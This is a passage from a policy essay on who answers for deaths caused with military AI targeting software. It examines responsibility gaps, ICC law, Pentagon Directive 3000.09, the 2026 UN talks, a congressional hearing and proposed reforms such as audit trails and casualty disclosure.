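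Van Diggelen and colleagues' definition is too strict for the systems armies now use. It rules out autonomous machine behaviour that influences the outcome of a moral decision, and a program that ranks targets does that. They themselves note that software which labels contacts "hostile" can lead people further down the chain to use force. Taken literally, their definition would forbid such software even if an officer checked every label. Their requirement of enough time and information is more useful, because an inspector could test whether a targeting office meets it.

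### Three failures in one strike

A gap, misplaced blame and a moral buffer are easy to confuse because one strike can produce all three. Suppose a program labels an ambulance as a rocket launcher because of a fault that no reasonable test would have revealed. The operator has eight seconds to decide and cannot see the image. He approves the strike and thinks of it as the computer's kill, and the army later reprimands him.

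| Failure | What goes wrong | In this case | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility gap | Nobody deserves blame for the death | No one could have anticipated the fault | Restricting weapons whose failures nobody can anticipate |
| Moral crumple zone | The operator takes blame he does not deserve | The army reprimands a man who could not check | Investigating the people who set his deadline and chose his display |
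| Moral buffer | The operator feels that the act is not his | He thinks the computer killed the driver | Showing him the evidence and making him explain his approvals |

A single different fact could change the diagnosis. If the engineers had seen the fault in trials and said nothing, they would deserve blame, so there would be no responsibility gap. Reprimanding the operator would then be even more unjust, because it would shield the engineers. If the operator had had the image and five minutes to check it, the reprimand could be fair, and the moral buffer might explain why he never looked.

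If the engineers hid the fault and the army investigated nobody, none of the remedies in the table would be enough. Some people would deserve blame, but no institution would have questioned them. Writers sometimes call this a responsibility gap too, but the term misleadingly suggests a puzzle about machines when the problem is that nobody with authority investigated.

### War crimes and command responsibility

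Under the rules of the International Criminal Court (ICC), a person generally commits a war crime only with intent and knowledge. He must mean to cause the result, or know that it will follow in the ordinary course of events. Carelessness is not enough, and an honest mistake about the facts is a defence if it means he lacked the required intent. An officer who believes a name on a list belongs to a militant does not intend to kill a civilian, however weak his grounds. People who act on a persuasive but mistaken target file can therefore have a defence.

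The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted a lower standard for attacks on civilians, under which recklessness could be enough to convict. That standard would make it easier to convict an officer who knew that one name in ten was wrong and still refused to check. The wording of the ICC's statute leaves less room for convictions based on recklessness. Neither the United States nor Israel is a member of the ICC, but the court claims jurisdiction over crimes in Gaza because Palestine has joined.

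Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a military commander is criminally responsible for crimes by forces under his control if he knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is much easier to prove than intent, so the doctrine seems like the natural way to hold senior officers responsible.

Command responsibility depends on a subordinate having committed a crime. A program cannot commit one, and a subordinate who honestly believed the program may not have committed one either. The commander may then escape liability under this doctrine even if he knew the checks were poor. A prosecutor would have to argue that the commander himself committed a crime, for instance by launching attacks he knew to be indiscriminate.

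Devitt cites a proposal to base meaningful human control on the commander's existing duties. The commander would have to keep enough control to prevent and suppress violations of the law of war by his forces, which means understanding what a weapon can and cannot do and limiting where and for how long it operates. He might need to add supervision where there are many civilians. The proposal concerns weapons that choose targets themselves, but the same reasoning applies to software that recommends targets. A commander who cannot say how old his target records are does not understand the system well enough to meet the duty.

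There are ways to hold people to account besides criminal courts. American military law makes neglect of duty an offence even when no harm was intended, so commanders can already charge an officer who carelessly skips a check. A state can also owe compensation for violations of the law of war when no individual is guilty. Compensation helps families, but it does not settle who must explain the decision.

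### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a person need not approve every shot.

The revision changed little. An official quoted on the website of DoD ManTech, a Pentagon manufacturing programme, called it "a clarification, not a major change". According to Lawfare, a legal publication, some leaders in the department had treated the old version as a bureaucratic barrier to developing autonomous systems, and the revision aimed mainly at clarity.

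"Appropriate" is a sensible word for a rule that has to cover both a gun defending a ship and a missile aimed at a building, but Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, points out that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. Without a definition, it is hard to show that anyone has broken the rule. An officer who spends 20 seconds on a target has used some judgement, and his superiors decide whether that amount was appropriate.

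The directive also has limited application to software that only recommends targets. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets an operator has selected. The classification depends on what counts as selecting a target. If a program finds a building, ranks it and drafts the legal case for bombing it, an officer who clicks "approve" counts as having selected it. The directive then treats the missile as semi-autonomous and does not treat the program as a weapon.

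The directive's strictest safeguard, a review by senior officials, applies to certain autonomous weapons but not to semi-autonomous ones. It also exempts supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden attack, where Adams's argument about speed was strongest. The exemption for defensive weapons is reasonable. The treatment of targeting software is harder to defend, because a single click can move a strike into the less scrutinized category even if the officer examined nothing. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means and that the Pentagon should update its definitions.

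President Trump ordered a revision on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required it to review the text every year. It is unclear whether the department met the deadline, and a Military Times account of the September hearing still cites the 2023 version.

The memorandum makes commanders and agency heads "responsible and accountable", but the obligations concern free speech, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and Americans' privacy. It also states that AI can help to minimise harm to civilians, but not who should answer when AI fails to do so. It defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and correct it as needed, and a system with a person on the loop could meet that definition.

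The military's targeting doctrine is moving the same way. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a version that the Pentagon approved in April without announcing it. The document contrasts current systems, in which a human initiates actions, with future ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says the speed of war and adversaries' progress in AI may require completely autonomous systems, as Adams forecast in 2001. It also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The document and the official can both be right, because the new chapter is about future systems, which the official's assurance does not cover.

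The Pentagon's 2021 principles for responsible AI apply to AI in general, and a recent audit suggests that projects follow them unevenly. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a review by the Government Accountability Office, which surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said that their project's requirements did not align with the principles. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, as the principles recommend.

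Ten projects are too few to represent 300, and some were at an early stage. The staffing figures don't have these limitations. The office that helps teach the principles had authority to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three of those posts by February 2026.

### The UN talks of November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 members. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted them to start negotiating a binding agreement in 2026. Before a conference in Geneva that November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting those negotiations.

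WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report, says that on 21 November countries at the UN talks agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* adds that they left open whether future measures would be legally binding. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The convention works by consensus, so one government can block a proposal that all the others support.

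Those 100 countries could write a treaty elsewhere. It would bind only the states that joined, and the states with the most advanced weapons would probably stay out. It might still influence them over time by making some practices harder to defend in public.

Governments also use different words for the human's role. The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that Britain requires "appropriate human oversight", while NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. In September 2025, 42 states, not including Australia, jointly called for "meaningful human control".

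Even a strong treaty might fail to cover the systems that Israel and the United States have used to find targets. The Geneva talks concern weapons that select and attack targets with little or no human intervention. A government could say that its targeting software does not attack anything and that an officer approves every strike. To cover such software, negotiators would have to define how much an officer must do for his approval to count as human intervention.

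### The September 2026 hearing

That was also the main question at the September hearing on military AI held by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives. Military Times reports that the commission opened with a story from Kirkuk, Iraq, in 2004. An American squad leader, Nick Ellison, met two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding.

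The story shows what a person on the spot can notice, though the commission chose a case that ended well. Unlike an officer approving targets from a database, Ellison could see the man's face and give an order that took effect at once.

Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She said that AI had compressed some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes, and doubted that one person supervising several systems could recognise a bad recommendation in time. She wanted operators to be tested under realistic time pressure, including on whether they can interrupt a system. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA warned that a faster kill chain makes it hard to establish afterwards whether anyone exercised real judgement.

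Chapa advised lawmakers to focus less on how autonomous a system is and more on whether it relies on statistical inference, what happens when it fails in a particular place, and whether anyone can audit its decisions. These questions apply equally to a weapon that fires and a program that only recommends, so they avoid the directive's difficulty of determining who selected the target.

Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment cautioned against treating AI as the source of every problem. AI can also help verify intelligence and detect changes in images. If commanders decide to accept a certain level of civilian harm, he said, the machine works within a framework that people set. The limits on civilian deaths in Gaza that Israeli officers described support his point.

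By Feldstein's reasoning, the person to question is whoever signed the order. But the software can also change the order's effect. A limit of 20 deaths per target might allow 200 deaths if analysts find ten suspects by hand, and 20,000 if a program supplies 1,000. A commander who keeps the same limit after getting the program has made a new decision and should have to justify the limit again.

### What the proposals would repair

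The most detailed proposal for a legal minimum of human involvement is in the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027. Liang reports that it would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and require systems to allow supervision, intervention and manual control, and to give their controllers adequate monitoring data. The bill would forbid using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It covers military AI as well as autonomous weapons, so it may apply to some software that the directive leaves out.

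Such a law would make it harder for the Pentagon to remove people from decisions without asking Congress, but it would do less for the operators who remain. A stop button doesn't help an operator who has no time to press it, and requiring a human operator may also ensure that there is someone convenient to blame. Congress could reduce that danger by requiring a named senior officer to confirm, before a campaign, that reviewers have enough time and current information. If reviewers lacked either, the inquiry would have to start with that officer.

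Enforcement is another weakness. The bill relies on the Pentagon's office for operational testing to establish that the systems work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds. The House version mostly requires the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues as it does so.

Neither version was law by mid-November. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that the House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 in July, while the Senate has not taken up its own since a procedural vote failed that month. Committee staff were negotiating a compromise. If Congress does not pass one by 3 January 2027, the bills expire and Congress has to start again under Democratic leadership. Jack Reed, who co-sponsored the bill that the Senate text is largely based on, is in line to chair the Senate committee.

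Klasing's proposal is narrower. She wants the Pentagon to disclose whether AI contributed to the civilian casualties it reports to Congress each year. Federal law requires the report but not this disclosure. The disclosure would help with institutional accountability, because lawmakers could ask about particular strikes without waiting for a leak. Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch told the hearing that much of what the public knows about military AI has come from journalists and whistleblowers.

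The entries would mislead readers unless the Pentagon also reported how many strikes used AI in total. If 950 of 1,000 strikes used AI, including 90 of the 100 that harmed civilians, the entries alone would make AI look dangerous. Yet about 9 percent of the strikes with AI would have harmed civilians, compared with 20 percent of the 50 without it. Even this comparison would be rough, since commanders may use AI for different kinds of targets. The reports would also omit every death that the Pentagon does not acknowledge.

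Audit trails would give investigators evidence. The Senate text would require systems to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. Chapa warned that a complex AI system's path to a recommendation can be difficult to reconstruct. Investigators could still learn a lot from simpler records, such as what was on the reviewer's screen, how old the images were and how long he looked at them. Investigators of the Vincennes and F/A-18 shootdowns lacked such records.

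The text would also create a central collection of reports on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This might prevent more deaths than the audit trails, because people can learn from a near miss before anyone is killed. The Patriot units in Kuwait could have learned from such reports about the false tracks seen in Jordan, if soldiers had not feared punishment for reporting them and someone had read the reports.

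Devitt proposes asking operators directly who was responsible for a decision. She adds questions about this to the critical decision method, in which an interviewer takes an experienced person through a difficult incident several times and asks what they noticed, what they expected and which other options they considered. She also recommends assessing AI as a workplace hazard, so that armed forces notice operators who have become detached or who feel too responsible for technology they barely control.

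Of these proposals, only this one tries to measure felt responsibility, so only it could detect a moral buffer directly. The answers might be valuable mainly for finding decisions that nobody thinks are theirs. If analysts say during an exercise that the lawyers check whether a record is current, and the lawyers say that the analysts do, the commander learns before a strike that neither group takes responsibility for the check. The answers would not show who deserves blame, since an operator may sincerely feel that a careless approval was not his doing. Operators would answer more honestly if the interviewer worked outside their chain of command and the interviews took place before anything had gone wrong.
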